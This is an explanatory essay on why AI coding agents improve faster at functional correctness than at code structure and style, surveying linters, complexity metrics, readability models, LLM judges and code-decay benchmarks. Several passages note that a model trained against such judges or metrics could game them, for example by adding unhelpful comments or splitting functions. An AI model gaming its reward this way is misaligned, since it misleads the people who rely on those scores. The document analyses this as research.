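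Custom rules are more useful for architecture. Lopopolo describes how the OpenAI team divided each part of its product into six layers, from data types to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers only in a fixed direction, and services that every part needs, such as logins, enter through a single interface. A linter can enforce this by reading each file's import statements and checking whether the rules allow a connection between the two files' layers. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions ArchUnit, a tool that enforces such rules as automated tests. It also cites research in which models without explicit guidance on architecture wrote tightly coupled code, where a change to one part tends to require changes to others.

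The OpenAI team also had rules for what it calls "taste", covering matters such as how the program writes its logs. These rules often began as comments in code review. The team first added the point to the project's documentation, and if that wasn't enough, turned it into a rule that a tool could check. A rule for the calendar project, with repair advice in its message like the team's own rules, might produce this:

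```text
intervals.py:18: error: exception handler returns an empty default
  Callers can't tell this from a real empty result. Let the error
  propagate, or handle it where the program can inform the user.
  [no-silent-default]
```

This rule checks what the handler does instead of which exceptions it names, so narrowing the exceptions would not prevent the warning. The message also gives the reason, which makes a superficial fix less likely.

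Before the team had such rules, it spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", because the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. Background agents now look for violations of the project's principles and propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo reports that the code doesn't always match human preferences, and that nobody yet knows whether the code's architecture will stay coherent over several years. The account comes from the company that sells the agent and gives no measurements of code quality before and after these changes.

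### How far custom rules can go

*ContextCov* (2026) turns the instructions in a project's agent file into checks. Its main example is the code editor VS Code. An agent might put a function that tidies up file paths next to the code that calls it, even though the project's layers require it to go elsewhere. *ContextCov* can detect this, as well as circular dependencies, from file locations and imports alone. For instructions about what a piece of code is for and which part of the program should be responsible for it, *ContextCov* uses a language model and reports only possible violations. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) similarly recommends linter rules for architecture but leaves the more subjective questions of taste, intent and architecture to people.

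A rule about the interval function can quickly cross that boundary. Suppose the calendar project already has a shared function, `ranges.merge`, and the team wants to stop agents from writing their own. A linter can easily forbid new functions called `merge_intervals`, but it would miss version B, which is called `process`. The rule could instead look for the comparison `x[0] <= res[-1][1]`, but it would then miss version A, which writes the same comparison as `start <= merged[-1][1]`. Each new pattern catches one more way of writing the function, and some will also match unrelated code.

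### What a custom rule costs

Even a clearly defined rule takes some work to implement. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, studied 113 rules from Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps. A developer can usually state a rule in a sentence or two, but the programs that implement these rules have a median length of 120 lines, and the longest has 1,732.

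One of the simpler rules warns against giving a fixed seed to `SecureRandom`, Java's generator of unpredictable numbers, because that makes the numbers predictable. To apply the rule, a linter has to find every call to a method named `setSeed`, check that the method belongs to `SecureRandom`, and work out whether the argument is a constant.

Language models can do much of the work of writing linter rules. Fakorede and colleagues gave four models from mid-2026 only the description of each rule. The best model wrote a working rule within five independent attempts in 61.1% of cases, or 64.6% when also given a code skeleton to complete. When the models could instead revise their code after compiler errors and failed tests, and look up the linter's documentation, they succeeded in 57% to 85% of cases. Each working rule cost 12 to 26 cents. Newer models would probably do better.

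These figures don't include all the work a new rule requires. The models received feedback from tests that Android's developers had already written, but a team with a new rule would have to write its own tests and describe the rule precisely. Fakorede and colleagues rejected 22 of the 152 rules they reviewed because the official description left out behaviour that the tests required. Someone also has to update a rule whenever the architecture changes, or it will start to reject good code.

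Of the generated rules that compiled but failed their tests, 87% missed code they should have reported. Without good tests, a team might overlook these mistakes, because a rule that misses a violation produces the same output as it would if there were no violation.

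## Why the rest of style has no cheap check

Custom linter rules can cover much of a project's architecture, but most judgements about structure and purpose remain out of their reach. The usual explanation for the gap between correctness and style depends on this shortage of checks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models improve fastest at tasks where software can score attempts cheaply and reliably.
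2. Software can score functional correctness cheaply and reliably.
3. Software can't do the same for structure or for fit with a codebase.
4. So models improve faster at correctness than at these parts of style.

The argument allows style to improve, as long as it improves more slowly.

### Do models improve fastest where scoring is cheap?

The first premise is the "verifier's law" that Wei proposed in 2025. Wei's main reason for it is that models learn faster when scores arrive quickly and track quality closely, because training can then update a model many times and each update carries a lot of information. Wei also points out that checking an answer can take far more or far less time than producing it. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. A new diet takes seconds to propose, but testing whether it works could take years.

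Karpathy, also writing in 2025, expects models to improve more slowly at tasks whose results aren't easy to check, because they can then improve only by imitating examples or by generalising from other tasks. Karpathy lists code among the tasks that improve quickly. The slower group includes tasks that combine context, real-world knowledge and common sense. Writing a working interval function belongs in the first group, but fitting it into a large project is more like the tasks in the second.

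Wei's benchmark evidence is limited because few benchmarks measure tasks that are hard to verify. Yao and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence because it changed only the reward. Their models' code passed the analyser's checks much more often, but only when the reward included the results of those checks.

The main objection is that training on correctness might also teach models to write clean code, so style could improve as fast as correctness without a check of its own. Kadam's comparison of thirteen models suggests that this transfer is only partial.

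O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* raises a different objection, that verification might turn out to be harder than training the models. That would reduce the number of tasks the law applies to without making it false.

### How cheap is a score for correctness?

Checking code by reading it is slow. Wei's answer is to write tests in advance, which can then check any number of solutions. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour writing tests for the interval function. Over 10,000 attempts in training, the tests cost one cent per attempt, plus a tiny amount of computing. Having the same engineer review each attempt for three minutes would cost $5 per attempt, or $50,000 in total.

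The initial work can still be a serious obstacle. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) notes that self-contained programs with tests are scarce even for programming contests, and that writing them by hand on a large scale is impractical. Automatically written tests often have poor coverage, and it is hard to specify what a test should require for an open-ended task.

Their alternative is a verifier, a model that evaluates programs without running them. They collected solutions to 4,903 contest problems, ran them against tests, and built lists of two to five programs in which exactly one was fully correct. They trained verifiers to pick out the correct one. The best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 88.0% of the time when each wrong program failed at least half of its tests. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. The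 method still depends on tests during training, but the trained verifier can evaluate code that has no tests.

Tests can also be too strict about details such as function names. For some FrontierCode tasks, Lu and colleagues have a language model adapt the tests to each solution before running them. This extra step takes more compute and can introduce errors.

The second premise is therefore true for short problems with clear specifications but only partly true for work on real projects. This doesn't undermine the argument, which requires only that correctness be easier to score than style.

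### Two patches that print the same warning

Lu and colleagues describe a FrontierCode task that shows how tests can miss a structural fault. In a C++ project called jsonschema, which prints warnings in many places, the model must write a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function adds the prefix `warning:` and always prints to standard error, the usual output channel for problems. The model must then use it for every warning.

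Some warnings run to several lines. The project's maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it. Here is a simplified version of the two patches:

```cpp
// The maintainer's version
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may still use them.\n";

// The model's version
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
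std::cerr << "Other files may still use them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, because `std::cerr` is also standard error. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of the warning in the model's version will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen.

A test could catch this particular fault by redirecting the helper and checking whether the whole message follows, or a linter rule could report any `std::cerr` straight after `LOG_WARNING()`. But someone would have to foresee the fault before writing either check.

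Tests for correctness need much less foresight than checks for style. A test that `[[1, 3], [3, 5]]` becomes `[[1, 5]]` catches a failure to merge touching intervals in any version of the interval function, because the mistake appears in the output. A structural fault appears only in the source text, where it can take many forms, or in the effort needed for a later change that nobody has specified yet. Whether code fits a project also depends on the rest of the project.

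A faulty measure of quality is also harder to correct than a faulty test. Lu and colleagues explain that each solution is either correct or incorrect, so a developer can examine a single misjudged solution and fix the test. A quality score has to rank several working solutions, so correcting it requires comparing them and deciding how much each fault matters.

With a general measure of quality, no one would have to foresee every fault. Researchers have tried complexity formulas, statistical models of readability, and language models as judges.

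### Complexity metrics mostly measure size

*Cyclomatic complexity* is one plus the number of points at which a program's execution can branch. If we count each loop, `if`, `and`, and exception handler, version A of the interval function scores 4 and version B scores 8. The metric ranks the two correctly, but version B is also about twice as long, and both score about 0.4 per line. The metric therefore adds little to a line count here.

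The same is true on a much larger scale. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had older models write their own versions from each function's description. They then measured how well several metrics predicted the number of faults that static analysers reported. These are the correlations for the human-written Java code:

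| Metric | Correlation with reported faults | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Depth of nesting | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume (from counts of operators and operands) | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Longer code contains more places where an analyser can find a fault, which accounts for most of the original correlations. The few strong correlations that remained elsewhere in the data were specific to one model or one analyser rule.

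This study counts analyser reports, so it can't show whether complexity makes code harder for people to work with. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 human ratings that examined Cognitive Complexity, a newer metric that gives extra weight to nesting. Code with higher scores tended to take longer to read and be rated less clear, but the results were mixed on whether readers understood it correctly.

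*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that cyclomatic complexity is an indicator of structure, not a validated measure of maintainability. It suggests measuring how often changes fail, how long a developer takes to modify code after a fault appears, and how much effort reviewers spend. These measures reflect maintainability more directly, but they take far too long to collect for scoring attempts in training.

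Other simple measures can distinguish agents' code from that of established projects. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, Sebastian (2026) found that the number of lines a change adds was a surprisingly good sign of sloppy code. Sebastian also discusses two measures from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, averaged 0.33 in agents' code and 0.15 in established projects. *Erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions, averaged 0.68 in agents' code and 0.31 in established projects.

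A duplicate detector that ignores variable names would catch version B's second loop, so some structural faults are easy to check for. But distinguishing agents' code from other code isn't the same as measuring how easy code is to maintain. Sebastian also warns that line counts would become uninformative if developers optimised for them.

### Readability models disagree with people and with each other

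A readability model predicts how readable people would find a piece of code. Its developers ask people to rate many snippets, measure features such as line length, and fit a formula or a neural network to the ratings. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) compared such models on six sets of human ratings, 1,100 samples in all. They also tested two current language models and a readability model of their own. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The first four rows are older readability models, named after their developers.

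| Method | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Scalabrino | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Dorn | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.62 |
| Mi | 0.28 | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Wang and Barr | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The older models predict some sets of ratings better than others. Dorn's model does best on Dorn's own ratings, but its scores are almost unrelated to the ratings from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. One snippet in the collection calculates the day of the week using a table of numbers hidden in a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, but four established models ranked it above at least 74% of the other samples.

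Existing readability models also transfer poorly to code written by language models. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers rated 120 Java methods written by a language model. The readability models' scores generally had fairly low correlations with these ratings, although Scalabrino's model reached a moderate one.

Wang and Barr's model combines 11 features. Some are simple, such as the number of operators per line. Others use a small language model to measure how predictable the code is. If the language model gives the next token *t* a probability of *p*(*t*), the token's *surprisal* is

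surprisal = −log₂ *p*(*t*)

A token with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. Names that suit their context tend to be more predictable than vague or misleading ones, so surprisal gives some indication of whether a name fits, which Pylint's naming rule can't.

The average of 0.64 comes from predicting each set of ratings after fitting the model to the other five. It may be slightly too high, because Wang and Barr used all six sets to choose the features. The model would also be easy to game, since spreading one expression over several lines reduces the number of operators per line. Like the other methods in the table, it scores code in isolation, so it can't detect that a project already has a function for merging ranges.

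A single readability score can also hide differences in what makes code hard to read. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) used a readability model to compare code written by people with code written by language models. The overall scores were broadly similar, but the kinds of readability problems differed.

### How well do model judges agree with people?

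A language model might judge style better than a formula because it can read names and infer what code is for, but early results were discouraging. Kadam reports that in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo and colleagues, 2025), models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python. Scalabrino's much simpler model reached 0.31 in Java.

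Current judges seem to do better. GPT-6.1 Sol's average correlation of 0.54 in Wang and Barr's comparison is much higher than those earlier figures, though they aren't directly comparable because the ratings and the type of correlation differ. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models* reports a similar figure for people in earlier studies, where an individual's ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the group average.

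Even so, current judges appear to be worse than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that three leading models' readability ratings agreed with people's significantly less than a matched human baseline did. This is stronger evidence than a comparison across studies, because human agreement varies from one set of ratings to another. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 judges on developers' preferences between pieces of code. The best judges agreed with the developers only 6% to 18% more than random guessing would.

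Model judges are good at detecting obvious damage to code. Wang and Barr made code from well-maintained projects worse in 13 ways, such as shortening names, removing comments and inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the damaged version lower in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. It was less reliable at ranking ordinary code. In one case, 121 people rated a three-statement snippet, and its average score was in the bottom sixth of its set. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged the one-letter name, the unexplained numbers and the overlong final line, but still gave the snippet 18 out of 20.

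Names and comments can also affect a judge's score. They should to some extent, because good ones make code easier to read. But Kadam cites a study in which superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments, changed every judge's scores, even when the judge had to write tests first. A model trained against such a judge could raise its reward by adding comments that don't help the reader.

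The wording around the code can also affect a judge's verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges which of two pieces of code was correct and added irrelevant cues to the prompt. On one task, distracting text cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%, although the code hadn't changed. Judgements of style could easily be less stable than these judgements of correctness, because style has no right answer to check them against.

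Scores also vary when a judge evaluates the same code again, though this seems to be a smaller problem. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found some variation in about 9% to 15% of runs.

Part of the disagreement comes from the human ratings. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations it examined contradicted one another. METR's maintainers likewise approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Still, readability may not be purely a matter of taste. Sergeyuk (2024) surveyed ten Java developers with similar experience and found significant agreement, although earlier work by the same team had found little consensus among developers. Averaging many people's ratings reduces noise, but collecting them multiplies the work.

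The obstacle to using model judges is therefore reliability rather than price. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed prompts of only about 1,100 tokens per judgement, which is cheap enough for training. The third premise is too strong if it means that software can't score structure at all. Some scores that take little compute are informative, but none measures structure or fit as dependably as a good test suite measures behaviour.

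### Does training on tests make style worse?

We have seen why training might do little to improve style. Training for correctness might also make style worse, for example by encouraging defensive code. We can work out when this would happen under GRPO, the training method from earlier sections.

Suppose some attempts at a problem include a catch-all exception handler and others don't. Let *p*₁ be the share of attempts with the handler that pass the tests, and *p*₀ the share of the others that pass. In a large group, the average advantage of attempts with the handler exceeds that of the others by

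(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / standard deviation

If the handler has no effect on the tests, this difference is zero. Chance may strengthen the habit in one group and weaken it in another, but the effect has no consistent direction. If the handler raises the pass rate from 50% to 52%, the difference is about 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. This is small, but it would favour the handler on every problem where the handler helps.

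A handler could help if the tests go beyond the stated specification. If one of them expects an empty list when the interval function receives malformed input, version B passes and version A fails. If the test expects an error instead, the result is reversed. Extra comments might also help, because writing a comment before a difficult line could help the model plan it. Both mechanisms are conjectures.

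The measured effects are small or mixed. When Yao and colleagues trained models on tests alone, the models' code satisfied the analyser a little less often than before, but its results give little information about defensive habits or comments. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, however, wrong programs broke style rules more often than correct ones, so rewarding correct programs might improve style slightly.

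Training might also make code longer, since GRPO's usual formula can lengthen responses. Kadam also cites research on training with human preferences, where much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. That research used preferences rather than tests, and Kadam notes that no study has directly measured how either mechanism affects code quality.

Code by models isn't always longer than code by people, either. In Improta and colleagues' main comparison, functions by older models had about half as many lines as the human versions. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's functions averaged 79% to 99% of the human length, depending on the language. *SWE-CI* found that models' patches to existing projects were shorter than people's but had worse Maintainability Index scores, and suggests that people used the extra lines for useful abstractions. The verbosity in SlopCodeBench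 appeared in programs that agents had extended many times. Length therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and these studies don't isolate the effect of training on tests.

### Other explanations for the gap

Even if all three premises are roughly true, something else could be causing most of the gap. The main alternatives make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Structure has no reliable, cheap check | Style that tools can check improves quickly, and the rest improves slowly |
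| Agents don't know the project's conventions | Stating the conventions closes most of the gap |
| Agents get one attempt without review | Review and a chance to revise close most of the gap |
| Laboratories put correctness first | Style catches up once laboratories give it similar effort |

FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on testing, linting and style, yet models still write many patches that a maintainer would reject, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. But written guidelines leave a lot out. The style guidelines for the logging task specify only which commit to start from, so the model had to infer from the helper's purpose that whole messages should go through it. The benchmark also doesn't report results without the guidelines, so it can't show how much they help.

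General instructions to write good code seem to achieve little. In Kadam's experiments, such instructions increased the number of maintainability issues for every model and hardly changed complexity or the scores given by model judges. On SlopCodeBench, guidance about quality made the first versions of programs cleaner, but the code then deteriorated as quickly as it did without the guidance. Neither result rules out a larger benefit from specific, well-written conventions.

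METR named the lack of review as a limitation of its study. Kadam tested a version of this explanation by adding a reviewer agent, a second model that comments on the first one's code. With the same number of model calls, generating several solutions and keeping the best-ranked one did at least as well in most comparisons, even on measures the ranking didn't use. A maintainer's comments might help much more, but that would also support the original argument, because the maintainer would be supplying feedback that no automated check provides.

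If the missing check is the main cause, models should do best on the parts of style that tools can measure. There is some evidence that they do. The models in *SWE-CI* did better than people on Pylint, and on 600 of Improta and colleagues' tasks, analysers reported 933 faults in Claude Opus 4.8's code and 947 in the human versions. The evidence that models do worse on what tools can't measure is weaker, because *SWE-CI* relies on the Maintainability Index for this, and that index mostly tracks code size.

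The priorities of laboratories probably matter too. Different priorities could explain why GPT-5 did worse on code quality than Anthropic's models in METR's study, though so could different training data. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy attributes progress in coding only partly to verifiable rewards. Yao and colleagues improved small models' style with existing tools, as did Robeyns and Aitchison, which suggests that larger laboratories could have made similar gains earlier if they had tried.

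But those tools mainly cover the part of style that linters can check. For structure and fit, a laboratory's priorities are hard to separate from what it can measure. A laboratory that put structure first would still need a dependable way to score many thousands of attempts, and even FrontierCode relies on a language model to grade some of its criteria.

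## Whether messy code causes later failures that tests can catch

No test of current behaviour can distinguish versions A and B of the interval function, but a test of a later change might. Suppose the calendar's owner decides that meetings that only touch should no longer be merged. In version A, an agent changes one `<=` to `<`, and the function correctly returns `[[1, 3], [3, 5]]` unchanged. In version B, a test of the new rule would fail after the same edit to the first loop, because the duplicate second loop still merges the two intervals.

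Tests of later changes could give a delayed, indirect signal about style, without anyone having to define good structure or write a rule for each fault. But the signal is useful only if messy code causes enough later failures and developers can trace those failures to the code that caused them.

### Why a late failure is hard to trace

Even in this example, the signal could easily disappear. An agent that runs the new test will see the failure, find the second loop and fix it too. Both versions then pass and differ only in the extra work. If the next request is about time zones, the agent may never touch the loops.

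Small differences also take many attempts to detect. Suppose agents succeed at the next change 95% of the time when they start from version A and 90% from version B. An experiment would need about 430 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A failure in a longer series of changes has many possible causes. An agent that makes a functional mistake on 5% of requests will get through 20 requests without one only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), however clean its code is. If training gave the whole series a single score, a duplicate loop written for the third request would get the same credit or blame as everything else the agent wrote.

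### How agents' code decays

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study of this process. Its first release had 20 problems, each split into a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its earlier program. It keeps its files but not its previous conversation, so it has to work out the design from the code. The specifications describe only what the program must do, and the agent can't see the tests.

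In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. At the first checkpoint, the tool searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes `.py` in its search loop passes the first set of tests but has to restructure the program at the second checkpoint.

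Orlanski and colleagues measured decay with erosion and verbosity, the two measures mentioned in the previous section. For erosion, each function *f* has a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of source lines:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a calendar program has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
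|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 16 | 100 | 160 |
| `load_events` | 5 | 36 | 30 |
| `format_time` | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Only `main` is above the threshold, so erosion is 160 / 200 = 0.8. If an agent split `main` into four functions with a complexity of about 5 each, erosion would fall to zero, even if the program's branching logic stayed the same.

Verbosity counts duplicated lines and lines that match a list of wasteful patterns:

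verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a pattern / all lines

A line that qualifies for both reasons counts once. If a duplicate detector marks both loops in version B, it marks 10 of the 19 lines, or about 0.53. A rule that flags the unused `count` would raise this to 11 of 19, or about 0.58. Version B's erosion is zero because its complexity is only 8.

Erosion rose in 80% of the agents' runs and verbosity in about 90%. In a circuit simulator written by Claude Opus 4.6, the `main` function grew from 84 lines to 1,099 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 29 to 285. The function had nine branches for different commands, each repeating the same code for reading arguments.

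Agents' code scores more than twice as high on both measures as code from 48 established Python projects that people maintain. Those projects also decayed less over time. Erosion rose in 55% of those the researchers tracked, compared with 79% of the agents' runs.

The comparison is rough because the projects served different purposes from the agents' programs and had developed over years. High verbosity also isn't always a mistake. In a later comparison with 473 projects, the popular machine-learning library `transformers` scored 0.451, slightly above the agents' average of 0.44, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

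The agents' programs also failed many tests. None of the 11 models in the first release solved a whole problem. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 17.2% of checkpoints. By the final checkpoint, this rate averaged 0.5% across models. An expanded release has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. The best model on it, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

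These low rates don't show that messy code caused the failures. A mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later checkpoint count as failed, because the old tests stay in the suite. Agents did much better on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or illustrates. Error handling accounted for most of the decline over time.

### Does cleaner structure prevent failures?

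If structural erosion caused failures, programs with more of it should do worse at the next checkpoint. In the expanded release, the correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was only −0.018, although an early description of the project, *slop code bench*, had reported that accumulated erosion held back progress. The correlation was −0.042 for duplication. It was −0.212 for the number of lines, but that may be because larger programs belong to harder problems.

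Experiments that change the code's structure are better evidence than correlations. Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex to avoid oversized functions, needless defensive checks and similar faults. This cut the verbosity of the first version by about a third for both models and reduced erosion, but it didn't slow the later decay. Pass rates didn't improve consistently, and GPT-5.4's runs cost 48% more.

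The published results for newer models are incomplete. In October 2026, the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page still listed nothing newer than GPT-5.5. But *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models on 35 of the benchmark's problems: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Whenever an agent changed its code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A comparison group received the same general instructions but no measurements.

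In the comparison group, final erosion ranged from 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna, so some newer models still write heavily eroded code. Repeated complexity reports removed nearly all of the erosion for every model and kept it low at every checkpoint, which Orlanski and colleagues' instructions could not do.

Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. In both groups, Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them. This left only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion for three of the models. The programs did become somewhat simpler, since total branching in these models' code fell by 14% to 21%.

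The cleaner programs were no more correct. Agents that received reports on both complexity and test coverage had an estimated pass rate on hidden tests 1.7 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1 for the difference. Some other analyses showed a small but statistically significant drop.

Lower erosion therefore didn't prevent later failures in either experiment. Erosion may be a poor measure of the faults that make code hard to change, which would fit the weak validity of other static metrics. Or these programs may have been too small for structure to matter much. Chapados and colleagues expect the benefits to appear in much larger codebases, but they haven't tested this.

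### Building on human code and on agents' code

Researchers can avoid relying on metrics by giving an agent the same task twice, once on code that people wrote and once on code that an agent wrote. If the agent-written code is harder to change, attempts that start from it should succeed less often.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built such a comparison, called CodeThread, from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks. For each task, it works as follows:

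1. Remove the bodies of the functions that the task concerns.
2. Have an agent write them again from a description.
3. Keep the rewrite only if it passes the project's existing tests but doesn't already solve the task.
4. Have the agent attempt the task on its own rewrite and, separately, on the original human code.

Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three, though one of those gains, of 6.2 points, was measured on only 16 tasks. The average loss was about 4 points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring.

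Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded from one starting point but not the other. Differences in the complexity and length of the inherited code did not help predict which attempt would succeed. Changes the rewrite had made to input validation or error handling were a better predictor. When the rewrite had made such changes, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high.

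In one type of change, the agent's code returned `None` for a missing attribute where the human code would have raised an error. Version B's exception handler similarly returns an empty list. Such code is a style fault only if the specification doesn't define the behaviour, and here the later task may have depended on it. A language model traced the failing test to a change of this kind in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

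*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences from 50 Python projects. Each sequence consists of three real changes to the same project. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The researchers ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

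Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. The table uses this stricter standard and divides the tasks by whether the agent's earlier code was already failing those tests:

| Later tasks | Number | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
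| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% is partly a result of the scoring, which required an agent to repair the old failures as well as complete the new task. But agents' success rate on the new tasks alone was also 7.6 points lower when the inherited code was broken. In one project, an agent's code for splitting text into lines dropped the line endings and failed hidden tests. On the next task, the agent read that code, copied the method into another function and failed again.

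When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. After Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that the earlier code had already solved or that they couldn't check, the agents' code had an advantage of 2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including length and complexity, and none predicted when those changes would hinder the next task. Simpler changes were more often associated with a success that occurred only on the agents' code, but the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

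One case does show a design choice causing a later failure. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers had defined a replacement once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the uses that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The project's later code used `xrange` in new places, which worked with the developers' definition but crashed with the agent's changes. The agent's version then failed eight of ten tests for the third task, which had nothing to do with `xrange`.

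### Mistakes matter more than authorship

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found a similar pattern with stronger models and longer sequences. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent doesn't learn the results. The table shows how often three of the models completed the next request from different starting points:

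| Model | Developers' code | Agent's code that passed all tests | One failed request beneath | Three or more beneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 61.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% |

The two right-hand columns partly reflect difficulty, since failures accumulate in harder chains. But Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 points higher on the broken code. Failure rates on the developers' code and on agents' code that had passed its tests differed by less than 4 points for every model. That smaller difference might come from the code's structure, or from mistakes that even the hidden tests missed.

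These results are harder to reconcile with CodeThread, where agents did worse even though the inherited code had passed the existing tests. That study used older models, which may have seen the human code in training because the benchmarks are public. The existing tests may also have covered the rewritten functions less thoroughly than SWE-Maintain's tests covered the earlier changes. Tests with gaps would miss the kind of change in error handling that Patel and colleagues found.

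Undetected functional mistakes seem to cause many more later failures than messy structure does. However, structure may matter more in larger projects than in those in SWE-Maintain, which have a median of only 1,744 lines. The developers' changes to them are also small, with a median of 17 lines. An agent can read most of such a project before it edits anything, so duplicate code is much less likely to cause it to make a mistake.

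### Evidence from working projects

Developers also care how long a change takes, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in these projects with the change over the same period in projects that didn't adopt Cursor. This helps separate Cursor's effect from trends that affect all projects.

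Development sped up considerably after projects adopted Cursor, but only temporarily, while the increases in code complexity and static analysis warnings lasted. We would expect this pattern if messier code slowed down later work, but it could have other causes, such as developers using Cursor less once the novelty wore off. Projects also chose whether to adopt Cursor, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

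*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled trial by Borg and colleagues, found that using AI to write code made no significant overall difference to how long other developers later took to change it or to the quality of the resulting code. The trial had 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without AI assistants, and others then extended the resulting programs without AI.

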